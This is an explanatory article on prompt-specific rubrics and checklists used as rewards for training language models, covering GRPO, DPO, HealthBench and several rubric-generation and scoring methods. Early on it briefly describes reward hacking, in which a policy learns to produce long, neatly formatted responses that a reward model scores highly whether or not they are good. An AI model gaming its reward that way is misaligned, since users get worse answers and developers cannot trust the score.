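# Prompt-specific rubrics and checklists as reward signals for language models

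## What a prompt-specific rubric is, and what it replaces

A prompt-specific rubric is a set of criteria for grading responses to one particular prompt. A person or a language model reads the prompt and writes the criteria, often with a weight on each, and a judge (usually another model) decides which of them a response meets. The word comes from education, where, according to the survey *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a rubric sets out which aspects of an answer to assess and what strong and weak work looks like. Researchers first used rubrics to test language models. During 2024 and 2025 they began to train models with them too, using the judge's verdicts to compute the reward, which is the number the model is trained to increase.

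### Where a reward comes from

A chatbot begins as a model that predicts text. Its developers fine-tune it on example conversations and then usually apply reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, generates responses to a prompt, and each response is called a rollout. A scoring procedure gives each rollout a number, and an algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

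In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two responses, and developers train a reward model on many such comparisons to give any new response a single score. This works for any subject on which someone can collect comparisons. But the reward model's standard of quality is stored in its parameters, where nobody can read or edit it, and Wolfe notes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that the model can learn to score responses on incidental features of the data, such as length and formatting. The policy then learns to write long, neatly formatted responses whether or not they are good. This is a case of reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without an improvement in the quality it is meant to represent.

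A model judge is cheaper because developers skip the comparisons and prompt an existing language model to score the response, say from 1 to 10. According to Wolfe, model judges are known to favour longer responses, whichever response comes first in the prompt, and their own writing. Verifiable rewards avoid most of these biases. A program compares the final answer with a known one, or runs the policy's code against tests. These rewards are hard to exploit, but they exist only where a program can check the outcome, which it can't do for medical advice, a letter of complaint or a research summary.

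Two training methods recur in the work on rubrics, and they use scores differently. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, scores them $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and gives each one an advantage, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Responses with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely. With four rollouts scored 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If all four score 0.8, every numerator is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise says the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with its peers from that prompt. A reward for GRPO therefore has to distinguish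 between responses to the *same* prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small gaps. Two rollouts scored 0.80 and 0.81 get advantages of −1 and 1, even if the difference is only noise in the judge.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs only a better and a worse response to each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes fitting the policy directly to such preferences with a simple cross-entropy loss and no reinforcement learning loop, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens the process to supervised learning. A scoring scheme can still supply the pairs by deciding which response is better, but the standard loss ignores how far apart the two scores are.

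### Scoring every prompt on the same axes

Before prompt-specific rubrics, a developer who wanted more than one opaque score usually rated every response on the same few qualities, or fixed axes. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) is a well-documented example. Its dataset has 63,967 instructions, each answered by four models drawn from a pool of 17. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty, using a written guide to what the scores meant on each axis. It saw all four responses to an instruction at once, to keep its scoring consistent, and wrote a rationale for each score. Cui and colleagues then averaged each response's four scores and trained a reward model on the result.

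Scoring separate aspects of quality seems to have helped a little. Cui and colleagues' reward model predicted human preferences on four datasets with 71.0% accuracy on average, against 69.9% for a version trained on one overall score. They point out that the gap could also be due to GPT-4 giving the overall scores to responses one at a time, without the others to compare.

Splitting the score into axes does not settle what a particular prompt requires. In one example from Cui and colleagues, a user asks for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D supplements. GPT-4, scoring instruction following, gives 4 to a response which says that opinions vary but many experts recommend taking it with a meal containing healthy fats. It deducts a point because the response could say more about the factors that influence timing, although the user had not asked about them. A much longer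 response, with a numbered list and a closing paragraph of cautions, gets 5. The guide for the axis describes how completely a response must follow the instruction, but not what following this particular instruction involves, so GPT-4 rewarded detail. Cui and colleagues present the scores as accurate annotation, and a reader could agree, but nothing in the guide would resolve a disagreement about them.

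Averaging adds a second problem. Suppose the user had asked for a single sentence. A good essay might score 5 on helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty and 2 on instruction following, for an average of 4.25. A correct single sentence might score 5 on instruction following, 4 on truthfulness and honesty and 3 on helpfulness, for an average of 4. The essay gets the higher average even though it broke the user's only explicit condition. Giving instruction following more weight would fix the ranking for this prompt but distort it for others. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) objects more generally that any fixed set of scoring prompts, however large, rests on the assumption that it can cover everything that matters.

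### The definition

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the definition that much later work follows. For a prompt $x$, the rubric is a set of $k$ pairs

$$\{(w_j, c_j)\}_{j=1}^{k}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j(x, \hat{y})$ equals 1 if the response $\hat{y}$ satisfies the criterion and 0 if it does not. Some definitions are looser on the second part; *The Rules of the Game*, for instance, lets each score take any value from 0 to 1. What makes the rubric prompt-specific is that the text of the criteria changes with $x$. A judge who scores helpfulness also reads the prompt, but the word "helpfulness" and its guide stay the same for the next prompt and the one after.

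Gunjal and colleagues point out that a verifiable reward is the simplest case of their definition, with one criterion of weight 1 and a program that compares the response with the known answer. All other rubrics have more than one criterion or a criterion that requires judgment.

A checklist is a rubric whose items are yes/no questions. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* adds the condition that a response is acceptable if and only if the answer to every question is yes. The list therefore can't include unnecessary items, since a good response could fail one and be rejected. It must also include every requirement that matters, which is harder, because a bad response can get full marks if the writer overlooked the requirement it fails. Weighted rubrics give partial credit, so a single failed item matters less, but omitting a requirement causes the same problem.

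### Five standards applied to one prompt

People use "rubric" loosely, and several other kinds of written standard can guide a judge. The table shows five of them applied to the vitamin D question with a length limit: "In one sentence of at most 25 words, when should I take vitamin D?" The entries are illustrations.

| Standard | What it covers | What it might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Every prompt | Prefer the less harmful response. |
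| Domain rubric | Every health question | The response does not contradict medical evidence. It mentions a professional where the risk calls for one. |
| Scoring guide for a fixed axis | Every prompt, one quality | Instruction following: 5 for full compliance, 3 for partial compliance, 1 for none. |
| Test suite | Whatever code can check in the output | The program finds one sentence and 25 words or fewer. |
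| Prompt-specific rubric | This prompt | Recommends a meal that contains fat (weight 5). Keeps to one sentence of at most 25 words (weight 4). Leaves out doses, which the user did not ask about (weight 2). |

Like the rubric, the test suite is specific to the prompt, but code applies it, exactly and without judgment. It can therefore check only what code can measure, and it would pass a sentence telling the user to take vitamin D on an empty stomach. A rubric can include such tests by having a program check the length criterion and leaving the rest to the judge.

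The other three differ from the prompt-specific rubric in scope. Format doesn't reliably show scope, because ten yes/no questions that a developer applies to every prompt are still fixed axes, however fine-grained they look. The toolkit *AutoChecklist* (2026) also sorts methods by scope, separating checklists for a single input from checklists for a whole corpus. Scope is a matter of degree. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) treat constitutions, domain rubrics and prompt-specific rubrics as one kind of object that depends on the input to varying degrees.

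None of the five is itself a judge. The same model judge could apply the constitution, the domain rubric, the scoring guide or the prompt-specific rubric, and its biases would affect its judgments each time.

### From safety rules to rewards for single prompts

No single paper introduced prompt-specific rubrics. Wolfe describes a gradual change in which people gave model judges more and more detailed prompts, until those prompts amounted to rubrics. A few steps in that change stand out.

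At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted tighter control over how a model refuses unsafe requests. Constitutional AI, an earlier method in which a model gives feedback according to written principles, relied on guidelines such as "choose the response that is less harmful", and Mu and colleagues objected that this leaves the judge to decide what harmful means. They broke the desired behavior into propositions that are either true or false of a response: it contains a short apology, say, or it uses judgmental language. Each kind of request called for one of three response types (a brief refusal, a gentler refusal, or compliance), and each type had its own rules for ranking combinations of propositions. A grader model estimated the probability that each proposition was true. The training reward was then

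$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where $p$ is the prompt, $c$ the response, $R_{\text{rm}}$ the score from an ordinary reward model trained for helpfulness, and $\phi_i$ the features, which are mostly those probabilities. To fit the weights $w_i$, the researchers generated responses whose correct ranking they knew in advance, because they had asked a model for a perfect refusal, a flawed one and so on.

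On a measure that combines safety with usefulness, the method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety labels and 95.8 for one trained for helpfulness alone. Its advantage over human labels came mostly from refusing fewer harmless requests, since the two methods were comparable on safety. The result depended heavily on the grader, whose average accuracy on the propositions ranged from 44% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest. The method was still closer to a domain rubric than a prompt-specific one, because one set of rules served every request that called for the same type of response. But it showed that a judge's answers to narrow yes/no questions could be used directly in reinforcement learning.

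Also in 2024, Cook and colleagues had a model write an evaluation checklist for each instruction. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reproduces their template. The template calls for yes/no questions, usually two to eight, that cover every requirement clearly relevant to the instruction and reuse the instruction's wording where that fits.

OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of medical conversation, in May 2025. According to *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, an average of nearly ten per conversation. Each conversation has its own rubric (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). Each criterion is labelled with one of five axes (accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following)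 so that a developer can see where a model is weak. The judge scores the criteria but never the axes, which therefore do a different job from UltraFeedback's four.

A criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The score for a response is the sum of the points for all the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of the positive points available, with the result held between 0 and 1. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, print an example in which a clinician describes a patient with hemophilia whose blood pressure keeps dropping after a joint bleed:

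- tells the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences (+10)
- fails to direct the user to emergency help (−10)
- mentions fluid resuscitation (+7)
- recommends factor replacement with a specific dose (+8)

The response in their example recommended fluids and factor replacement but gave no dose and never told the clinician to call for help. On these four criteria it earns 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25, which becomes 0. The missing call for help counts twice, because the response fails to earn ten points and has another ten deducted. A score for a general axis such as accuracy would probably drop less for that omission, because what the response did say was largely sound. Liu and Liu note that most of the benchmark's conversations are synthetic and that 85% are in English, which limits how well it represents medicine.

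Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, class OpenAI's rules, Cook's checklists and HealthBench together as "atomic" rubrics, in which each criterion is either met or not met. A list of such yes/no verdicts is fairly easy to convert into a number, and in July 2025 two papers did this for single prompts. Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics as the reward in GRPO on questions in medicine and science, and *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* used checklists to pick the better and worse responses for DPO. The second paper needed checklists for 130,000 instructions, which would mean more than a million criteria at HealthBench's average number per prompt. Both papers used language models to write their criteria.

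## How criteria are written for a single prompt

Some rubric generators (models that write criteria) receive only the prompt. Others also receive sample responses, a reference answer that the developer trusts, or two responses that someone has already ranked. This extra material gives the generator more to write about, but somebody has to produce it, and it tends to influence the criteria. In each method below, the criteria are written before training begins and then stay fixed, although some other methods revise them as the policy changes.

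### The prompt alone

TICK, which uses the checklist template by Cook and colleagues described earlier, needs only the prompt. It therefore works on any prompt, including one a user has just typed.

A checklist written from the prompt alone can draw only on the prompt's wording and the generator's general knowledge. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* calls this the direct method and warns that the questions may just repeat the instruction. If a user asks for a persuasive cover letter, for example, the checklist might include "Is the letter persuasive?", which hardly helps a judge evaluate the letter.

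Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *RubricHub* that a generator that isn't shown a response often writes criteria that are generic, made up, or unrelated to what models produce for that prompt. They call this wider version of the problem "rubric drift".

### Responses of varying quality

The same checklist paper proposes a second method, which it calls candidate-based. It treats a requirement as anything whose absence would make a response fail, and it looks for requirements by giving the generator responses that are likely to fail in different ways:

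1. Four Qwen2.5 models, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, respond to the prompt.
2. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads the prompt and the responses and writes a checklist of all the ways a response could go wrong.
3. It gives each item an importance weight from 0 to 100.

The checklist for the prompt "make a sentence with 'dense'" covers whether the text contains the word (weight 100) and whether it is a coherent, grammatical sentence (weight 75). The dataset, WildChecklists, uses 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers also added the same item to every checklist, with a weight of 100, for whether the response addresses the request directly and in a suitable tone. In early experiments, policies trained without this item sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself.

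To compare the two methods, the researchers generated both kinds of checklist for the 500 instructions in InFoBench, a test of instruction following. GPT-4o rated all the checklists without being told which method had produced each one. The researchers also hand-rated checklists for 50 of the easier instructions.

| Quality of the checklist | GPT-4o: prompt alone | GPT-4o: with candidates | By hand: prompt alone | By hand: with candidates |
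|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomicity (one thing per item) | 98.6 | 99.0 | 68.0 | 90.0 |
| Comprehensiveness | 69.2 | 64.8 | 74.0 | 82.0 |
| Objectiveness | 88.9 | 89.7 | 88.5 | 91.9 |
| Naturalness (follows from the instruction) | 88.0 | 85.1 | 94.9 | 93.9 |
| Preferred overall (%) | 40.6 | 51.2 | 38.0 | 56.0 |

Manual and GPT-4o ratings both favored the candidate-based checklists overall, but they differed on where those checklists were better. In the manual ratings, atomicity improved most, from 68 to 90. GPT-4o gave both methods almost full marks for atomicity, so its ratings reveal little about the difference. Using candidates raised the manual rating for comprehensiveness from 74 to 82 but lowered GPT-4o's from 69.2 to 64.8. This disagreement could come from GPT-4o's judgment or from the harder instructions that only GPT-4o rated, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The main evidence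 that candidates make a checklist more complete is therefore a set of manual ratings on 50 easy instructions, made by the people who invented the method.

The training results are more useful, since they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the checklists. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on each kind. FollowBench tests whether a model can obey several constraints at once, and its hard satisfaction rate is the share of responses that meet all of them. That rate rose from 71.4 to 72.8 with checklists written from the prompt alone, and to 75.3 with candidate-based ones. On IFEval, which mostly checks formatting, the average went from 77.3 to 76.9 and 78.6 respectively. On InFoBench, both kinds raised the score by nearly the same amount, from 78.1 to 84.3 and 84.1. Candidate-based checklists therefore did about two points better on two of the three tests, though the researchers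 mention that IFEval scores varied somewhat between their models anyway. One of their explanations is that the model had already had a good deal of training on instructions, so it learns little from a checklist that only repeats the instruction.

Candidate responses give the generator examples of real model mistakes. But the checklist can easily miss a mistake that none of the four models made, and a model with half a billion parameters makes many mistakes that a stronger policy no longer makes. Weak responses are also not a reliable source of knowledge about the subject. One prompt in WildChecklists asks how dyspraxia, a coordination disorder, affects incident command in the fire service. Its five checklist items check whether the text explains the effect, flows logically, covers several effects, leaves out irrelevant information and is concise. None of them contains a fact about dyspraxia,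 so a fluent explanation that was wrong throughout could pass all five.

### A reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues supplied subject knowledge by giving the rubric generator a reference answer with each question. These answers came from existing medical and scientific datasets. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions, and o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model from OpenAI, wrote them for about 20,000 scientific ones.

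The template asks for 7 to 20 criteria, depending on how complex the question is. Each has a short title, a one-sentence description and a weight, and the description begins with one of four labels:

- Essential (weight 5): a fact or safety check without which the response is invalid.
- Important (3 or 4): reasoning or completeness that strongly affects quality.
- Optional (1 or 2): extra depth or helpful style.
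- Pitfall (−1 or −2): a common mistake or omission for this question.

Each criterion must also be self-contained, so that a non-expert judge can apply it without looking anything up. The template therefore specifies "Identifies (B)" instead of wording like "identifies the correct option". The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average, close to the minimum.

One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood) should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose) and then recommends about 150 mEq as a cautious start. The rubric has an essential criterion for the formula, another for recommending about 150 mEq, and an important criterion for explaining why the correction should be only partial. A judge with no medical training could check all three,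 which was not true of the dyspraxia checklist.

The drawback is that the rubric inherits the reference's errors and choices. If another starting dose were equally defensible, a response that recommended it would still fail an essential criterion. The template describes the reference as an ideal response that may not be exhaustive, for the generator to use only as guidance, but a criterion that specifies a number allows little variation.

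A reference can also contain too little information to help. For a question on whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, the reference is a single sentence stating that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol. The rubric has seven criteria, so the generator had to supply most of the content. The question also asks about "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers", and the generator copied the word into a criterion worth 4 points.

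The generator had the most difficulty with pitfalls. In the template, a pitfall describes a fault ("Does not mention ..."), and a response that fits the description loses a point. But one pitfall in the boric acid rubric, also weighted −1, says that the answer must *not* make a certain false assumption. Taken literally, this takes a point from a correct answer. For training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the numerical weights with a fixed value for each label and treated each pitfall as a positive criterion that a response meets by avoiding the error. Removing the pitfalls made no difference to the trained model's score on the medical benchmark HealthBench. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that it is hard for a generator to predict which errors a model will make. Sample responses would give the generator examples of some of these errors.

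References seem to help overall. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on HealthBench prompts with rubrics from several generators and tested them on 1,000 other prompts from the benchmark. With o3-mini as the generator, the policy scored 35.9% when the generator had references and 32.4% when it didn't. That 3.5-point difference is slightly larger than the 3.1-point gap between the best and worst of six generators without references, which scored 34.2% and 31.1%. References can be used only where a good answer already exists, as it usually does for medical exam questions but not for a request for feedback on a wedding speech.

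### A preferred and a rejected response

Developers often have no reference answer, but they do have pairs of responses with a label marking the better one, because they use the same kind of data to train reward models. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses these pairs to write criteria. Its generator receives the prompt, both responses and the label, and has to explain the preference. It writes two kinds of criteria. Hard rules are explicit conditions in the prompt, such as a word limit, which the generator can find without seeing a response. Principles are qualities the user didn't state, such as sound reasoning, and comparing the responses is supposed to help the generator identify them.

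Liu and colleagues then filter the rubrics. The model that wrote each rubric uses it to predict which of the two responses is better, this time without seeing the label. If the prediction is wrong, they discard the rubric.

This filter removes rubrics that contradict the preference they should explain, but passing it doesn't show that the explanation is right. If the preferred response is both more accurate and longer, a criterion that rewards detail would lead the model to the correct choice and pass the filter. The model might also have chosen correctly with no rubric. The preference labels also come from different sources. In the UltraFeedback portion of the data, the preferred response is the one that GPT-4 scored highest on the four fixed axes, so the prompt-specific criteria there explain preferences that GPT-4 formed with a general guide.

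Liu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on the surviving rubrics to write criteria from the prompt alone. It needs pairs only during training, and can then handle new prompts as TICK does. They also trained a judge on the same data. On tests where the judge must pick the better of two responses, the generator and judge together averaged 70.1%, compared with 57.7% when the same base model was only prompted to do both jobs. Because they trained both parts, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the generator.

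*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) divides the field into generators that developers train and fixed models that they prompt. Comparisons between the two groups can be misleading. For example, *Rubricon* (2026) tests its method against the OpenRubrics generator, which receives only the prompt. Rubricon also receives sample responses and any reference material in the dataset, so a difference in quality could come from the input rather than the method.

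Later work refines this approach. *CDRRM* (2026) first profiles each response, then generates a concise rubric that explains the difference between the profiles, with a filter much like that of Liu and colleagues. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) prompts a model for two to six criteria that the preferred response satisfies strictly better, excluding generic dimensions of quality. It also has a model write a new response that looks plausible to a casual reader but is worse in some substantive way. This provides a subtler contrast when the difference between two real responses is too obvious to be informative. *Rubrics on Trial* uses synthetic pairs exclusively, so it needs only the prompt to start.

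### Several strong responses

A rubric that separates good responses from bad ones may still fail to separate good ones from each other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that this is where a reward most needs to be accurate. Their argument starts from a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The ideal trained policy is

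$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the measured reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A response's probability grows exponentially with its reward, so training shifts the policy heavily toward whatever scores highest. Now assume that true quality and measured reward are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let $q(u)$ be the true quality of a response with measured reward $u$. The true quality that the policy reaches after training is then a weighted average of $q$:

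$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du}$$

With $\beta = 0.2$, the factor $e^{u/\beta}$ is about 148 times larger at the top of the scale than at the bottom. Mistaking a decent response for an excellent one therefore does much more harm than mistaking a terrible response for a poor one, which has almost no effect. In the researchers' calculations, a reward that ranked only the best 10% of responses correctly still came close to the best possible result once training had moved the policy a moderate distance.

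The even spread is an idealisation, and rubrics depart from it in an unhelpful way. When several strong responses meet every criterion, they all get the same score, and GRPO learns nothing from a group of equal scores. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for criteria that break the ties:

1. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the prompt alone.
2. Strong models write a pool of responses to the prompt.
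3. A judge scores the pool with the current rubric, and the two highest-scoring responses become the pair to compare.
4. GPT-4.1 identifies what distinguishes them and adds or sharpens criteria accordingly.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat with the new rubric.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on rubrics from different stages of this process. The first three columns of results show how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's response over one from a stronger version of the same model. The last column shows the HealthBench score of the model trained on medical prompts. "Good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. The diverse pairs came from a pool of 16 responses by several strong models.

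| Source of the rubric | General (% wins) | Health (% wins) | Finance (% wins) | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 31.3 | 21.7 | 37.2 | 0.300 |
| One good pair | 33.5 | 22.4 | 39.1 | 0.291 |
| One great pair | 36.8 | 26.5 | 42.2 | 0.316 |
| Four great pairs | 38.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 | 0.335 |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 39.7 | 34.4 | 49.6 | 0.351 |

Using a pair of merely good responses barely improved on using the prompt alone, and it slightly lowered the HealthBench score. Great pairs improved all the results. GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and chose the winners. The researchers did this so that any shortfall would be due to the rubric and not to different judging standards, but it means the win rates can't show whether anyone else would agree. HealthBench scores, which also rose with great pairs, are better evidence of that because physicians wrote the benchmark's criteria.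 On general prompts, fine-tuning on Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses gave a win rate of 35.9%, better than reinforcement learning with the first rubric. A developer who has the great responses could just train on them, and reinforcement learning does better on these prompts only after the rubric is refined.

RubricHub uses strong responses at a larger scale. In the first stage, a model writes criteria from the prompt, one response and a set of written principles about what makes a criterion clear and relevant. In the second, several models from different companies, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, do the same, and a model merges their lists by removing duplicates and resolving conflicts. Li and colleagues hope that the merged list will include criteria a single model would miss. In the third stage, a model studies two of the highest-scoring responses and adds criteria that distinguish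 exceptional responses from excellent ones. For example, a criterion that asks whether code is correct might lead to one about handling an edge case in linear time.

The dataset has about 110,000 prompts, and those on writing and medicine have more than 30 criteria each on average. Even Qwen3-235B, a large open model, earns only about 0.6 of the available score, which leaves room for a policy to improve. In the most direct comparison, Li and colleagues wrote new rubrics for the medical questions of Gunjal and colleagues and trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on each set. The HealthBench score was 47.7 with the old rubrics and 62.1 with the new. The three stages may account for only part of this large difference, because the models that generated the new rubrics were also newer and much stronger than GPT-4o.

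Criteria that distinguish between excellent responses may check for something the user didn't want, and the win rates don't show this. For example, a criterion might check that a script runs in linear time, which doesn't matter to someone who only wants to rename 40 photos. A criterion that separates strong responses gives GRPO a signal, but it makes the reward more precise only if the prompt requires what the criterion checks.

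### Rewriting the prompt

All the methods so far take the prompt as given. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *QUBRIC* that the prompt is often the real obstacle. A request such as "explain machine learning" has so many good answers that no list of specific criteria could cover them. A rubric generator can either write vague criteria or pick one good answer and check for its features. Their example of the second outcome is a request for a profile-editing form built with the web framework Angular. The rubric required a method called getErrorMessage(), which many good forms don't have, along with other details of one possible implementation.

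One aim in writing a criterion is to include the knowledge needed to apply it. For example, a criterion that requires a "scientifically accurate explanation" of why water expands when it freezes relies on the judge to know the science, so a better criterion is whether the response attributes the expansion to hydrogen bonding. In one comparison, four judge models agreed more closely with a reference judge on criteria that contained the answer than on vaguer ones (a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, of 0.72 compared with 0.61), although only 59 of the criteria were of the vaguer type.

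To make such criteria possible, they change the prompts before training:

1. Four strong "teacher" models answer the original prompt, and a model extracts key points from their answers.
2. A model picks one or two key points and writes a narrower prompt, usually a realistic scenario, to which those points are the only correct core answer.
3. A check confirms that the key points still answer the new prompt and that the scenario doesn't give them away.
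4. The generator compares a teacher's response with a weaker one from the policy and writes criteria for what the policy missed, for what the two share, and for any explicit constraints.
5. A filter keeps only prompts on which the untrained policy passes between 20% and 50% of the criteria.

For instance, "Explain how can I do machine learning trading" becomes a question about a trader whose model is 95% accurate on historical data but loses money in live trading. The trader processed all the data before splitting it into training and test sets. A response meets the criterion if it identifies the leak of future information into training as the flaw.

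The key points in step 1 matter because a model asked to narrow prompts without them tended to bring in documents that the original prompt never mentioned. In one case, a request for slides introducing automated software testing became a question about the exact definition in version 4.0 of a professional glossary. The generator then wrote a criterion requiring the response to state that it had no access to the glossary. All four sampled responses tried to answer the question, so they all failed the criterion and the policy could learn nothing from it.

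Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately on the difficult prompts of Arena-Hard, where a judge compares responses in pairs. The starting model scored 71.0. Training with rubrics for the original prompts lowered this to 68.6, while the full method raised it to 76.5. Rewriting the prompts into scenarios without key points gave 73.6. Writing criteria from the teacher's response alone, without a policy response to compare, gave 71.1, which agrees with the earlier evidence that seeing real failures helps. The full method lowered the score on IFEval's formatting tests by 1.7 points.

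Even with the new prompts, the criteria still depend on the responses behind them. In the rewritten version of the software testing example, a response must propose Cypress and Selenium, even though other combinations of tools could work. The method also works only when the prompt can be changed. A developer can swap one training prompt for another, and the swap seems to produce a better model. But rewriting can change what the user asked. One person asked what testosterone level is safe for men, and the rewritten prompt asks about an Olympic powerlifter with a reading of 1,450 ng/dL. To grade a response to what someone actually typed, the prompt has to stay as it is, however vague.

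## How criteria are scored and combined into a reward

To turn a rubric into a reward, a judge, sometimes with help from a program, scores the response on each criterion, and an aggregation rule combines the scores into one number. The choice of rule matters even when the criteria are good and the judge makes no mistakes, because some rules give the same reward to a response with a trivial gap and a response that never answers the question.

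### Scoring one criterion

The simplest score for a criterion is a yes or no. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a toolkit for grading with rubrics, uses a separate judge call for each criterion so that the judge's opinion of one quality doesn't affect its verdict on another. The judge can also answer that it cannot assess a criterion, and the developer decides in advance whether it then counts as a failure, earns partial credit or drops out of the total.

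*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* uses a judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to score each checklist item from 0 to 100. The scores vary from one attempt to the next, so the researchers sample 25 and take the mean.

Language models are poor at checking some simple properties of text, such as whether it contains the letter R at least three times. In one method, a model writes a verification program for items like this, but only if it is highly confident that code can check the requirement exactly. The program returns 0 or 100, and the item's final score is the average of that result and the judge's score.

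Averaging the program's score with the judge's limits the damage from a bad program. In one example, a user asked for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" and the response was a jumble of fragments from several languages. The program gave it 100 and the judge gave it 0, so the average was 50. But averaging also reduces the effect of a correct program. If a response exceeds a word limit and the program gives it 0, but the judge overlooks the violation and gives it 90, the item scores 45.

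To see what each kind of scoring contributes, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with both kinds and with only one. The table shows the share of FollowBench responses that met all their constraints, and the results for two types of constraint. Format constraints concern layout, and content constraints narrow what an open-ended answer should discuss.

| Scoring used in training | Average | Format | Content |
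|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no further training | 71.4 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Programs only | 73.6 | 62.7 | 59.2 |
| Judge only | 73.8 | 68.7 | 55.2 |
| Judge and programs | 75.3 | 64.0 | 66.4 |

Combining the judge with verification programs did best on average, 1.5 points above the judge alone, but the reason is unclear. The judge alone did better on format, where programs should help most. The combination's advantage came from content constraints, which code can rarely check. When the researchers trained the base version of the model, which has had no instruction training, removing the programs raised the average from 51.7 to 55.3.

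*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that graded scores may also separate success from failure more widely on some criteria than on others. Suppose a judge typically gives 90 for meeting a word limit and 10 for missing it, but 80 for a friendly tone and 60 for an unfriendly one. With equal weights, the word limit affects the total four times as much as the tone, although the developer meant them to count equally. To correct this, the paper applies a nonlinear function to each score before adding them up.

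### Adding up the scores

Gunjal and colleagues combine yes/no verdicts with a normalized weighted sum:

$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

The reward is the total weight of the criteria that the response meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. A verifiable reward is the special case with one criterion of weight 1, where $r = c_1$ and $c_1$ is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 otherwise.

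The formula needs a change when some weights are negative. Suppose the positive weights add up to 22 and there is one pitfall with a weight of −1. The denominator is then 21, and a perfect response scores 22/21. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore divide by the positive weights only, as HealthBench does, and also hold each response's score between 0 and 1:

$$r = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}\right)$$

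For a negative criterion, $c_j = 1$ means that the response commits the fault. If a rubric contains only negative criteria, the score starts at 1, and each fault the response commits lowers it by that fault's share of the total penalty.

For GRPO, rewording each pitfall as a positive criterion, as Gunjal and colleagues did, has almost the same effect as giving it a negative weight. Let $P$ be the total positive weight, $N$ the total size of the penalties, and $s$ the score with negative weights before clipping. The reworded version gives $(Ps + N)/(P + N)$, which scales and shifts every rollout's reward equally and so leaves the advantages unchanged. The two versions differ when negative scores are clipped to 0. If a developer clips each response's score in the hemophilia example from HealthBench, a response with −3 points and another with −10 both get 0, so GRPO gives them the same advantage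 even though the second is worse.

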